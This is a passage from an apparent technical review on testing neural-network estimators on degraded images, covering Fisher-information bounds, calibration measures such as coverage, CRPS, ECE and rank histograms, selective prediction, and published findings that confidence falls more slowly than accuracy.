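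Janin-Potiron and colleagues then added photon noise and read noise, and trained two networks on different ranges of star brightness, measured in magnitudes, where a higher number means a dimmer star. The error of the network trained on magnitudes 8 to 15 stayed about 8% above that of the dedicated networks throughout the tested range. The network trained on magnitudes 15 to 18 did well on stars dimmer than magnitude 17, but it could not use the extra light from brighter stars. Its error on those levelled off near 60 nanometres, while a dedicated network's error approached 22.

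Training on a given severity doesn't guarantee good results at that severity. Another network, trained on a wide range of image sharpness, came within a nanometre of the dedicated networks on the sharper half of the range but was several tens of nanometres worse on the blurriest images. Janin-Potiron and colleagues suggest that training favoured the sharper images because this reduced the overall loss. Without the dedicated networks for comparison, the whole rise in error would have looked like an effect of the atmosphere. All these scores exclude outliers, so they don't measure rare large errors.

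A dedicated network's error is only an upper limit on the unavoidable error, since that network may be inefficient too. A larger error from the general network proves that it is wasting information. If the errors match, both networks may still be inefficient, particularly if they have the same design. The dedicated network also has an unfair advantage if only the general one has to infer the severity from the image. For the spot, where a formula gives the bound, a tester could train dedicated networks at two or three severities and check how close their errors come to it.

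### Estimating the bound from data

The other substitute is to estimate the Fisher information from many recorded images. Starshynov, Weimar and colleagues (2025), in *Model-free estimation of the Cramér-Rao bound for deep-learning microscopy in complex media*, did so for a small reflecting square hidden behind a flowing suspension of particles. Laser light scattered by the particles covers the image with random speckle, and a network has to find the square's position from one frame. Their method has four steps:

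1. Combine the pixels into new variables that are as independent of one another as possible.
2. Make a histogram of each variable over tens of thousands of frames.
3. Shift the images slightly in both directions and make the histograms again.
4. Calculate each variable's Fisher information from the change in its histogram, and add up the results.

On simulated data with a known answer, the method recovered the true information to within about 3% on average. The experiment measured severity as optical thickness, which is the length of the light's path through the liquid divided by the average distance between scattering events. At a thickness of 4.2, the estimated bound was 5.0 micrometres. The best network's random error rose from about 2.5 micrometres without the particles to 12.8 micrometres at a thickness of 5. This error was very close to the bound in thin samples and further from it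 in thick ones.

Early in training, some networks had errors below the bound because they output zero for every image, which gives no random error but a large bias. Starshynov and colleagues therefore measured the final network's bias across the field of view and subtracted it before comparing the network's error with the bound.

The estimated bound is itself uncertain by about 30%, mostly because the result depends on the size of the shift. Efficiency depends on the square of the bound, so a calculated 50% could mean anything from about 25% to 85%. Comparisons between similar datasets are much safer, with an uncertainty of a few percent in the ratio of their bounds. One such comparison used squares of three sizes at a thickness of 2.5:

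| Width of the square (display pixels) | Estimated bound | Network's random error | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.9 µm | 5.2 µm | 31% |
| 5 | 3.1 µm | 5.5 µm | 32% |
| 2 | 5.5 µm | 20.7 µm | 7% |

The smallest square reflects less light and has shorter edges, so some loss of precision was inevitable. If the efficiency had stayed at 32%, the error would have been about 9.8 micrometres, but the network's error was twice that. Part of the difference might be explained by a sharp threshold below which no estimator could have followed the bound.

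Weimar and colleagues use a simpler calculation that needs only the average image m and the covariance matrix C of the pixels:

$$J(\theta)=\left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}C^{-1}\left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

J equals the Fisher information for pure photon noise. For other noise, J can be smaller than the Fisher information but never larger, so an efficiency based on J is either right or too high. The covariance can include offsets shared by a whole column, so the formula is suitable for random banding.

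They applied this approach, with a refinement that brings J closer to the full information, to very dim photographs of a shape on a movable slide. The network's output retained about 80% of the information in the images when the network was trained on 13 positions. The loss depended on how many positions it had to learn, and training on only the central three left no measurable loss at those positions. A network trained for a wide range of conditions may therefore be somewhat inefficient even on clean images, so the tester should compare its efficiency at each severity with its efficiency on clean images as well as with 100%.

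## Testing whether stated uncertainty still matches the error

An estimator can't recover information that a degraded image has lost, but it can output a larger uncertainty. To check whether the increase is the right size, the tester needs only the true values, estimates and stated uncertainties from the degradation test.

### What an estimator may state

The simplest statement of uncertainty is a standard error s. Some estimators give an interval that should contain the true value in a given share of cases, such as 95%, called the nominal level. Others give a full probability distribution, either as a formula or as a set of random draws. Classifiers give a probability for each class.

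A tester can turn a standard error s into a 95% interval by taking the estimate ± 1.96 s, but only if the errors follow a bell curve. People often assume this for convenience, as Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) note in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, from a European project on optical pulse sensors. The assumption can fail for a very dim spot, because the image may contain two plausible peaks, one from the molecule and one from a clump of noise, and a single estimate between them with a large standard error describes neither.

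*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) shows that when a problem has several plausible answers, accuracy scores can favor a network that predicts the distribution of answers less well. On 10,000 simulated events, a plain regression network had a smaller RMSE than two networks that output full distributions, but those two did better on every measure of the distribution.

### Noisy data and limited training

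Photon noise would displace the estimated position even if the network were perfect. Researchers call the uncertainty from this noise aleatoric, or data, uncertainty. The rest is epistemic, or model, uncertainty, which exists because the network learned from a limited set of examples. More training images reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty. Degrading the images can raise both, since low light adds noise and an unfamiliar blur produces images unlike those the network was trained on.

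| Method | How it works | What it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Variance output | The network outputs an estimate and a variance | Data uncertainty |
| Ensemble | Several networks, trained from different random starts, each give an estimate | Model uncertainty, plus data uncertainty if each member outputs a variance |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network runs many times with random units switched off | The same as an ensemble |
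| Posterior network | The network outputs the distribution of true values consistent with the image and the training range | Data uncertainty and prior knowledge |

A variance-output network learns how large its variance should be from the size of its own errors during training, without being given target variances. It has therefore not been trained to predict variance at severities that the training images did not include.

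An ensemble of M networks with estimates θ̂ₘ and stated errors sₘ combines the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$s_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m}s_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m}\left(\hat\theta_m-\hat\theta_*\right)^2$$

where θ̂₊ in the usual notation is written θ̂\* and stands for the average estimate. The first term is data uncertainty, and the second, the disagreement between members, is model uncertainty.

Suppose five spot networks each have a stated error of 0.041 pixels for an image with only 100 photons, where the actual error is 0.130 pixels. The image's noise pushes all five estimates in the same direction. If the estimates differ by only 0.03 pixels, the ensemble's stated error is √(0.041² + 0.03²) = 0.051 pixels, which is still far too small. An ensemble also cannot detect a bias that its members share. For example, if the camera's gain drops by 10% and every member estimates 900 photons instead of 1,000,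 there is no disagreement between them to reveal the error.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that ensembles capture the model uncertainty that comes from randomness in the training procedure. This appears to be the largest part of model uncertainty, but ensembles don't capture how the network would differ if it had been trained on another set of images. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it needs only one trained network. According to Harris and colleagues, its members may be too alike because they all derive from that network, and the result depends on how many units are switched off.

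*Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Thiele, 2026) derives that a posterior network would learn the exact distribution if it had unlimited simulations and a flexible enough design. With few simulations, its output can be quite wrong. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) shows that such networks can be overconfident, and reduces the problem with Bayesian neural networks, which account for some model uncertainty through a distribution over their weights.

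It is doubtful whether any method reliably separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Harris and colleagues note that popular methods give strongly correlated values for the two, and *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2024 investigation that found no method able to separate them reliably. The tests below therefore apply to the total stated uncertainty.

### Coverage

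For n images with true values θᵢ and stated intervals from lᵢ to uᵢ, coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value:

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\left[l_i\le\theta_i\le u_i\right]$$

At each severity, the tester calculates the share of images whose true value falls inside the stated interval and compares it with the nominal level. With 1,000 independent images, a well-calibrated 95% interval will usually contain the true value for between 93.6% and 96.4% of them.

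Suppose the spot network is as accurate as the photons allow, but always states the error that was right for the clean images, 0.041 pixels. As the light falls, the actual error rises and the intervals stay the same width:

| Photons | Actual error (pixels) | Stated error (pixels) | Coverage of 95% interval | Coverage of 68% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 95% | 68% |
| 500 | 0.058 | 0.041 | 83% | 52% |
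| 250 | 0.082 | 0.041 | 67% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.130 | 0.041 | 46% | 25% |

At 100 photons, the actual error is √10 (about 3.2) times the stated error. The interval of ±1.96 stated errors is therefore only ±0.62 actual errors, which covers 46% of a normal distribution.

Coverage below the nominal level is usually worse than coverage above it. Delaunoy argues that understated uncertainty can make scientists reject a correct theory, while overstated uncertainty can only stop them from rejecting a wrong one.

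Coverage does not measure the width of the intervals, though. If the true position is always somewhere in the image, an interval as wide as the image has 100% coverage and would pass a test that requires only "at least 95%". A program could even match a nominal level of 95% exactly without reading any pixels, by returning the whole image width for a random 95% of the images and an impossible position for the rest. *CLEAR* (2025) makes the related point that coverage does not measure adaptivity, meaning whether the intervals are wider for harder cases. The average width should therefore appear next to the coverage at every severity.

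### Bias

An interval can also miss because it is in the wrong place. The losses of digital gain described earlier are an example. In this table, the network states its random error correctly in every row:

| Gain loss | Bias (photons) | Random error, also stated (photons) | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 95% |
| 1% | −10 | 31 | 94% |
| 2% | −20 | 31 | 90% |
| 5% | −50 | 30 | 62% |
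| 10% | −100 | 28 | 6% |

At a 10% loss, the estimate is typically 100 photons too low, but the interval extends only 56 photons to each side. Widening the intervals would restore coverage, but correcting the gain would do so without making the measurement less precise.

Small biases matter more when the user averages frames. For example, the fixed banding of 2 photons lowers the coverage of the least-squares fit only to 87% in single frames. In an average of 100 frames, the shift caused by the banding is about eight times the random error, so an interval based on the random error alone almost never contains the true position.

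### Standardised residuals

To distinguish bias from a wrong spread, the tester can divide each error by its stated standard error:

$$z_i=\frac{\hat\theta_i-\theta_i}{s_i}$$

If the stated errors are right and the estimates are unbiased, these standardised residuals have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. With 1,000 normally distributed errors, the mean square rarely falls outside 0.91 to 1.09 by chance.

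At 100 photons, the network that always outputs an uncertainty of 0.041 pixels has z values with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 10. After the 10% gain loss, the normalized brightness residuals have a mean of −3.5 and a mean square of 13. Their variance around that mean is still 1, so the miscalibration comes entirely from bias. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) recommends checking the mean and the mean square separately within groups of images.

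A few very large errors can dominate the mean square. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) examines this problem. Suppose 1% of the positions are wrong by 5 pixels and the network states an uncertainty of 0.041 pixels for these too. The mean square rises from 1 to about 150, while the coverage falls only from 95% to 94%. A tester who sees the two measures disagree like this should plot the residuals.

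### Scores for a whole distribution

Three common scores combine accuracy and stated uncertainty in one number, and lower is better for all of them. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the true values were according to the stated distributions. For bell curves, it is

$$\mathrm{NLL}=\frac1n\sum_i\left[\frac{z_i^2}{2}+\ln s_i+\frac12\ln 2\pi\right]$$

The first term penalises stated errors that are too small, and the second penalises large ones.

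The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the stated cumulative distribution F with a step from 0 to 1 at the true value:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(t)-\mathbf 1[t\ge\theta]\right)^2dt$$

It has the units of the measurement, and for an estimator that gives a single value it equals the absolute error. For a bell curve, it works out as

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=s\left[z\left(2\Phi(z)-1\right)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right]$$

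where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ its cumulative distribution. If a network outputs M random draws θ̂ₘ instead of a formula, the tester can use the version in *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025), here for one quantity:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_m|\hat\theta_m-\theta|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m\ne h}|\hat\theta_m-\hat\theta_h|$$

For an estimator that gives only intervals, the interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width. With a nominal level of 1 − α, it is

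$$\mathrm{IS}=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-\theta,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(\theta-u,0)$$

A 95% interval that misses by 0.1 pixels therefore receives a penalty of 4 pixels.

The next table shows all these measures for four networks at 100 photons. The first three locate the spot with the same actual error, 0.130 pixels. The fourth ignores the image and always outputs the centre with an uncertainty of 2 pixels, which matches the spread of the molecules' positions in this test.

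| Stated error (pixels) | Coverage | Mean square of z | NLL | CRPS (pixels) | Interval score (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.130 (correct) | 95% | 1 | −0.62 | 0.073 | 0.61 |
| 0.082 | 78% | 2.5 | −0.33 | 0.076 | 0.86 |
| 0.041 | 46% | 10 | 2.73 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| 2 (ignores the image) | 95% | 1 | 2.11 | 1.13 | 9.35 |

Coverage and the standardised residuals can't distinguish the best network from the one that ignores the image. All three scores separate them, but they don't all rank the same network worst. The overconfident network understates its error threefold, which raises its CRPS by only 17% but makes its NLL worse than that of the network that ignores the image. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* warns that a reasonable CRPS doesn't imply calibration.

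Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared calibration measures on real and synthetic data and found that they often conflicted. The same adjustment to a model's uncertainties could even be an improvement by one measure and a deterioration by another, so a researcher could make a method look successful by choosing a measure that favors it.

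A score can also rise with severity even when the calibration is good. The correct network's CRPS triples from 0.023 pixels at 1,000 photons to 0.073 at 100 because the position is harder to determine. NLL also depends on the units. With pixels 100 nanometres wide, giving positions in nanometres instead of pixels would add 4.6 to every NLL in the table. Both scores are best for comparing estimators on the same images at the same severity.

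### Rank histograms

Rank histograms test the shape of the whole distribution. They come from weather forecasting, and statisticians call a closely related procedure for simulated data simulation-based calibration. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, set out a version that works as follows for the spot:

1. Draw a true position at random from the distribution used in training.
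2. Simulate an image of a spot there.
3. Run the network and draw M positions from its stated distribution, for example 99.
4. Count how many of these are smaller than the true position. This rank lies between 0 and M.
5. Repeat for many images and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the distributions are right, the true position is statistically indistinguishable from the draws, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. If the distributions are too narrow, the true position ranks near the ends too often and the histogram is U-shaped. For the network with a stated uncertainty of 0.041 pixels at 100 photons, the lowest and highest tenths of the ranks together contain 69% of the images, instead of the 20% expected from a flat histogram. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a constant bias produces a slope.

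*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that a U-shaped histogram may come from a bias that varies between cases rather than from understated uncertainty. If a column pattern moves half of the spots 0.1 pixels left and the other half 0.1 pixels right, the histogram is U-shaped even though the network's stated uncertainty matches the random error. Separate histograms for the two halves would slope in opposite directions.

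A flat histogram also does not show that the network uses the image, because a network that ignores the image and always returns the training distribution produces a perfectly flat one. Modrák and colleagues detect this fault by ranking a quantity that depends on both the position and the image, such as the probability of the observed pixel counts given each position. For a bright spot, the true position makes those counts far more probable than almost any position drawn from the training distribution does. The true position therefore ranks near the top in almost every image, and the histogram is no longer flat.

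Separate histograms for x and y don't test whether the network describes the relation between them. Thiele describes tests for several quantities at once. One of these tests checks how often a region around the most probable values contains the true combination.

### Class probabilities

A classifier's confidence is the probability that it gives to its chosen class. Among images with 80% confidence, a calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the images into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence with the accuracy in each bin:

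$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b. Lehmann and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. They also add a signed ECE, the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, which is positive when the classifier is overconfident.

The signed ECE is useful for showing the direction of a calibration failure, but it can be 0 even when a classifier is miscalibrated, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Suppose a classifier decides whether a frame contains one molecule or two. Half of its answers have a confidence of 90% and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 60% and are right 70% of the time. The ECE is 0.10, but the signed ECE is 0.

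Harris and colleagues point out that ECE uses only the confidence in the chosen class, although a doctor may also want to rely on the second most probable diagnosis. Most confidences are also near the top of the scale, so only a few equal-width bins affect the result. Calculating the error for every class, with equal numbers of images in each bin, reduces both problems.

Chance also inflates ECE. With 100 images in a bin and an accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy typically differs from the true one by about 3 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a measured ECE of about 0.03 on such bins, so the tester should keep the number of images and bins the same at every severity.

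The Brier score needs no bins. It is the squared difference between the stated probabilities p_k and the correct answer, summed over the classes and averaged over the images:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k\left(p_k(x_i)-\mathbf 1[y_i=k]\right)^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0 to 2. The example classifier scores 0.39, and would score 0.37 with the same answers and perfectly calibrated confidences. If two classes were equally common, a classifier that always gave each 50% would have an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.5. The Brier score thus detects an uninformative classifier, but it depends so much on accuracy that a 10-point error in confidence barely changes it.

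### Testing each severity separately

Stated uncertainty can rise with severity and still be miscalibrated. For the network in the earlier table with a stated error of 0.082 pixels at 100 photons, the stated error doubled from its value on clean images, but the actual error more than tripled. As a result, its 95% interval contains the true value only 78% of the time. A graph of stated error against severity would look reassuring unless it also showed the actual error.

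Pooling severities can hide even larger faults. Suppose the test set contains equal numbers of spots with 1,000 and 250 photons, and a network always states an error of 0.065 pixels:

| Photons | Actual error (pixels) | Coverage of 95% interval | Coverage of 68% interval | Mean square of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 99.8% | 89% | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.082 | 88% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Both together | 0.065 | 94% | 73% | 1.0 |

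The network overstates its error for bright spots and understates it for dim ones, but the pooled mean square is perfect and the pooled 95% coverage is only one percentage point too low.

Many regression studies use bins too, but sort images by stated uncertainty. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) compares the root-mean-square stated error with the actual RMSE in each of B bins:

$$\mathrm{ENCE}=\frac1B\sum_b\frac{\left|s_{\mathrm{rms},b}-\mathrm{RMSE}_b\right|}{s_{\mathrm{rms},b}}$$

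Wibbeke and colleagues consider it one of the two most dependable measures they tested. Harris and colleagues caution that its value grows with the square root of the number of bins when the model is well calibrated, because smaller bins are noisier.

ENCE would not detect the fault in the table. The network outputs the same uncertainty for every spot, so all the images fall into one bin, where the stated uncertainty matches the actual error. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) distinguishes consistency, which is calibration at each level of stated uncertainty, from adaptivity, which is calibration at each value of an input feature. When the stated uncertainty is constant, average calibration guarantees consistency but not adaptivity.

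In a degradation test, severity is the natural input feature to group by. Harris and colleagues suggest grouping signals by signal-to-noise ratio, and *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* evaluates weather forecasts separately under different conditions. Splitting the images this way leaves fewer in each group. If 1,000 images are divided among five severities, the coverage at each severity has a margin of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for all 1,000 together. Reusing all the images at every severity avoids this loss of precision.

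### Where the test images come from

Calibration tests of posterior networks normally use the simulator that produced the training data. Cooper, Norregaard and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation based inference pipeline of the ionization history*, simulated 39,000 measurements of a radio signal from the early universe and kept 3,900 for testing, including the coverage test. Nautival, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *OneFlowSBI*, checked a network on 1,000 new simulations for each of ten benchmark problems. These tests show whether the network learned what it could from the simulations, but they can't detect errors in the simulator, as both Thiele and Modrák and colleagues stress. Cooper and colleagues' simulations, for instance, assume perfect removal of foreground radiation, so their coverage test can't show what happens when some of it remains.

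A degradation test checks whether the stated uncertainty remains accurate when the images no longer match the simulator. In *Robust CMB B-mode analysis with Needlet-ILC and simulation-based inference*, Duivenvoorden, Surrao and colleagues (2025) trained a network to measure the imprint of early gravitational waves. They trained it on simulations with a simple model of dust in our galaxy, then tested it on more complex dust. When the true value was 0.010, the network estimated 0.0109 ± 0.0027. The small bias is encouraging, but measuring coverage would take many such trials with different noise.

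If the training images already include the degradation at random strengths, a failure at one severity is harder to interpret. Suppose the camera's gain varies by 5% in training and can't be inferred from a single image. The brightness of a 1,000-photon spot then has an uncertainty of 59 photons, and a network that always outputs 59 has 95% coverage on average over all gains. However, its coverage is over 99.9% when the gain is correct and 71% when the gain is 10% too low.

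Retraining on single images would not fix this, because the images don't contain the missing information. The network is calibrated for a user whose gain varies as it did in training, but not for one whose camera has settled at a 10% loss. The tester should therefore report the coverage at each severity and the average coverage, weighted by how often each severity occurs in use.

### Discarding the least certain cases

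Users often want uncertainty so they can discard bad measurements or send them to a person, which researchers call selective prediction. To test it, the tester sorts the images by stated uncertainty, discards the least certain share, and measures the error of the rest. Repeating this for different shares gives a curve of error against the share kept. Many papers call the share kept "coverage", but it is a different quantity from the coverage of intervals.

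This test depends only on the order of the stated uncertainties. Suppose half of the spots have 1,000 photons and half have 100, with an overall RMSE of 0.096 pixels, and the user discards the less certain half:

| Stated error at 1,000 and 100 photons (pixels) | Coverage of 95% interval at each | RMSE of the half kept (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.041 and 0.130 | 95% and 95% | 0.041 |
| 0.021 and 0.065 | 67% and 67% | 0.041 |
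| 0.096 and 0.096 | 100% and 85% | 0.096 |

The second network understates every error by half but still discards the spots with the largest errors. The third predicts the right error on average, but it can only discard spots at random, so it gains nothing from discarding them. Good selective prediction and average calibration are therefore not evidence of each other.

Confident errors are the most dangerous because discarding uncertain estimates doesn't reliably remove them. Suppose again that 1% of the position estimates are wrong by 5 pixels, for an RMSE of 0.5 pixels. Discarding the least certain 10% of estimates removes all the wrong ones if they have the largest stated errors. If their stated errors are similar to those of the other estimates, about nine-tenths of them remain and the RMSE stays at 0.5 pixels. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the gain in accuracy from discarding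 the least confident 10% shrank to zero as the images got worse.

Lehmann and colleagues also measure how much the area under the curve of error against share of images kept exceeds the area for a perfect ordering of the same errors. This measure can mislead when degradation is severe. Under strong sensor noise, it began to improve again only because the classifiers were close to guessing, so no ordering could reduce the error much.

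The tester should also try selection with a fixed threshold, since an instrument in use can't rank its images against a future test set. Suppose the user discards every spot with a stated error above 0.1 pixels. With the correct network in the table, the user discards all the 100-photon spots, and a run in poor light returns no measurements. With the second network, the user keeps all of them, although their actual error is 0.130 pixels.

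## What tests have found about calibration on degraded images

In nearly all published tests, calibration gets worse as images degrade, usually because confidence falls much more slowly than accuracy. The tests differ on which methods stay best calibrated, and most cover classifiers rather than estimators of a quantity.

### Two early comparisons

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller photographs, and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five intensities. They compared an ordinary network against Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, several Bayesian methods and temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained classifier's confidence using a single factor chosen on clean images.

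Under mild corruption, all the methods had similarly low ECE. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling still beat the ordinary network, but its ECE rose considerably, so good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones. Ensembles had the lowest ECE under strong corruption, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help at medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

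In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested ten regression methods on eight image datasets. They first adjusted each method's 90% intervals so that the intervals contained the true value for exactly 90% of the validation images. Coverage stayed close to 90% when the test images resembled the training images.

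Coverage fell sharply when the test images differed from the training images. In one test, networks were trained to count cells in images with 50 to 150 cells, then tested on images with 1 to 200. Even an ensemble's intervals contained only about 59% of the true counts. On the six datasets of real images, none of the five methods that made a prediction for every image reached 90% coverage. On tissue images from a different institution, most methods' intervals contained between 55% and 70% of the true values.

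These tests changed the scene, the site or the range of correct answers, but not the image quality. The tissue images come closest to a test of degradation, because the institutions prepared and stained their samples differently. The study shows that intervals adjusted on one kind of image can fail on another, but it did not measure how quickly coverage falls as blur or noise increases.

### Sixteen satellite-image encoders

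Lehmann and colleagues tested a much wider range of networks. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a small classifier trained on top of it, called the head, turns those numbers into class probabilities. Eight of the 16 encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. On clean images, the two trained groups were almost equally accurate and equally well calibrated.

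The table gives averages over four classification datasets. The accuracy is for all 16 encoders, and noise means photon noise with read noise.

| Images | Accuracy | ECE, satellite training | ECE, photograph training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
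| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Nearly every encoder became overconfident, so adding the ECE to the accuracy gives a rough estimate of average confidence. For noise at severity 3, this estimate is about 0.74. Compared with clean images, confidence fell by roughly 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 69.

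The table doesn't show that noise is inherently more harmful than blur, because the same severity number doesn't mean equal strength for both.

Rankings also changed. Kendall's τ compares two rankings by counting the pairs that appear in the same order in both. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order and 0 if half are, as would happen by chance.

| First ranking | Second ranking | τ | Pairs in the same order |
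|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy, cloud severity 3 | 0.39 | 70% |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy, noise severity 3 | 0.05 | 53% |
| Clean ECE | ECE, cloud severity 3 | 0.07 | 54% |
| ECE, cloud severity 3 | ECE, cloud severity 5 | 0.72 | 86% |

For use under cloud, choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would have been little better than choosing at random. This may be partly because the clean values were so close, between 0.020 and 0.064, that chance decided some of their order. With only 16 encoders, each τ is also uncertain, but the decline with severity appeared in all three kinds of degradation. The last row, however, shows that a test at moderate severity did predict the order at high severity.

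The same thing happened when the encoders labelled every pixel instead of the whole image. Under noise, τ between the clean and degraded calibration rankings fell from 0.57 at severity 1 to about 0.05 at severity 3.

### Why confidence might stay high

The satellite-trained encoders had a higher ECE than the others in all 15 combinations of degradation and severity, although their accuracy was only slightly lower. To find out why, Lehmann and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, which compares how a set of images is arranged in the representation before and after degradation. A value of 1 means the arrangement has not changed.

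The satellite-trained encoders averaged 0.82 and the photograph-trained ones 0.61, so the satellite-trained encoders' representations changed less, even though they lost as much of the information needed for the task. The head's confidence was also less closely linked to how far an image's representation had moved. With the satellite-trained encoders, 14% of test images had representations that moved further than the median, yet the head still gave a wrong answer with over 90% confidence, compared with 6% for the photograph-trained encoders.

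This suggests that if training teaches an encoder to ignore disturbances, it may produce nearly the same kind of numbers for a degraded image as for a clean one. The head's input would then contain little to lower its confidence.

However, the evidence is correlational. Encoders with more stable representations tended to have larger rises in ECE in all 15 conditions, but the correlation was typically about 0.4 and was statistically significant in only six. The conditions share the same encoders, so their results aren't independent. One encoder, Panopticon, was the least prone to confident errors despite its stable representation.

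Other explanations are possible. The two groups differ in architecture, size and training method, and training on ordinary photographs often includes deliberately blurred and recoloured copies. Separating these causes would require training encoders that differ only in their training images.

### Repairs fitted to clean images

Lehmann and colleagues tried three ways of improving the classifiers' calibration. The first was temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. They chose T using 400 clean images and kept it fixed. At cloud severity 3, the average ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-trained group and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph-trained group.

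Suppose a two-class classifier gives 90% confidence on clean images but is right 80% of the time. Dividing its logits by a temperature T of 1.59 corrects this. On degraded images, the same classifier gives 88% confidence and is right 55% of the time. Applying the same T lowers the confidence to 78%, which only reduces the gap from 33 points to 23. If the classifier had been well calibrated on clean images, T would have been 1 and its confidence on degraded images would have stayed at 88%.

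Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration. Of the encoders tested, Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE on clean images (0.064) and the lowest at cloud severity 3 (0.09), but scaling raised its ECE at that severity to about 0.16. Scaling must have corrected underconfidence on clean images, which made the encoder more overconfident under cloud.

The second repair was an ensemble of five heads. For the encoder OLMo-Base, it lowered the ECE at cloud severity 5 from 0.62 to about 0.44. For Prithvi, it helped slightly at severity 3 but made things slightly worse at severity 5. These gains look less consistent than those Ovadia and colleagues reported, probably because they trained ten complete networks separately, while all five heads here shared one frozen encoder. If the encoder hardly responds to cloud, every head receives the same misleading numbers. The newer result is therefore weak evidence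 against ensembles of complete networks.

The third repair replaced the head with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents many possible functions instead of one. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. It also took longer to train, and the first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

### When the best method changes

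A test on microscope images of blood found a similar trade-off. In *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification*, Hasan, Martuza and Alghamdi (2026) compared an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout and two versions of evidential learning, one of which penalized evidence for wrong classes. In evidential learning, a network outputs an amount of evidence for each class and is less confident when the total is small. Hasan and colleagues trained each method five times and tested it on 3,242 images from a separate collection.

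They measured calibration with ECE and error detection with a score called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results for degraded images are averages over three severities:

| Images | Accuracy of the four methods | Lowest ECE | Best error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
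| Clean | 99.8–99.9% | ordinary, 0.003 | ordinary, 0.998 |
| Blur | 98.6–98.9% | dropout, 0.007 | ordinary, 0.986 |
| Brightness | 87–89% | dropout, 0.061 | ordinary, 0.945 |
| Stain colour | 69–72% | evidential without penalty, 0.112 | dropout, 0.770 |
| Noise | 43–53% | evidential without penalty, 0.317 | evidential with penalty, 0.830 |

Some of these wins are too small to matter much. Under blur and brightness changes, the ordinary network's ECE was only 0.001 higher than dropout's. Under noise, the ordinary network's ECE was 0.500, much higher than the better evidential network's 0.317.

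On clean images, though, both evidential networks had an ECE of more than 0.14. They were right more than 99.8% of the time with an average confidence of about 85%, so almost all of that error must be underconfidence. A network that starts with low confidence has less room to become overconfident when accuracy falls. Some of the advantage under noise also comes from higher accuracy, 53% against 43%.

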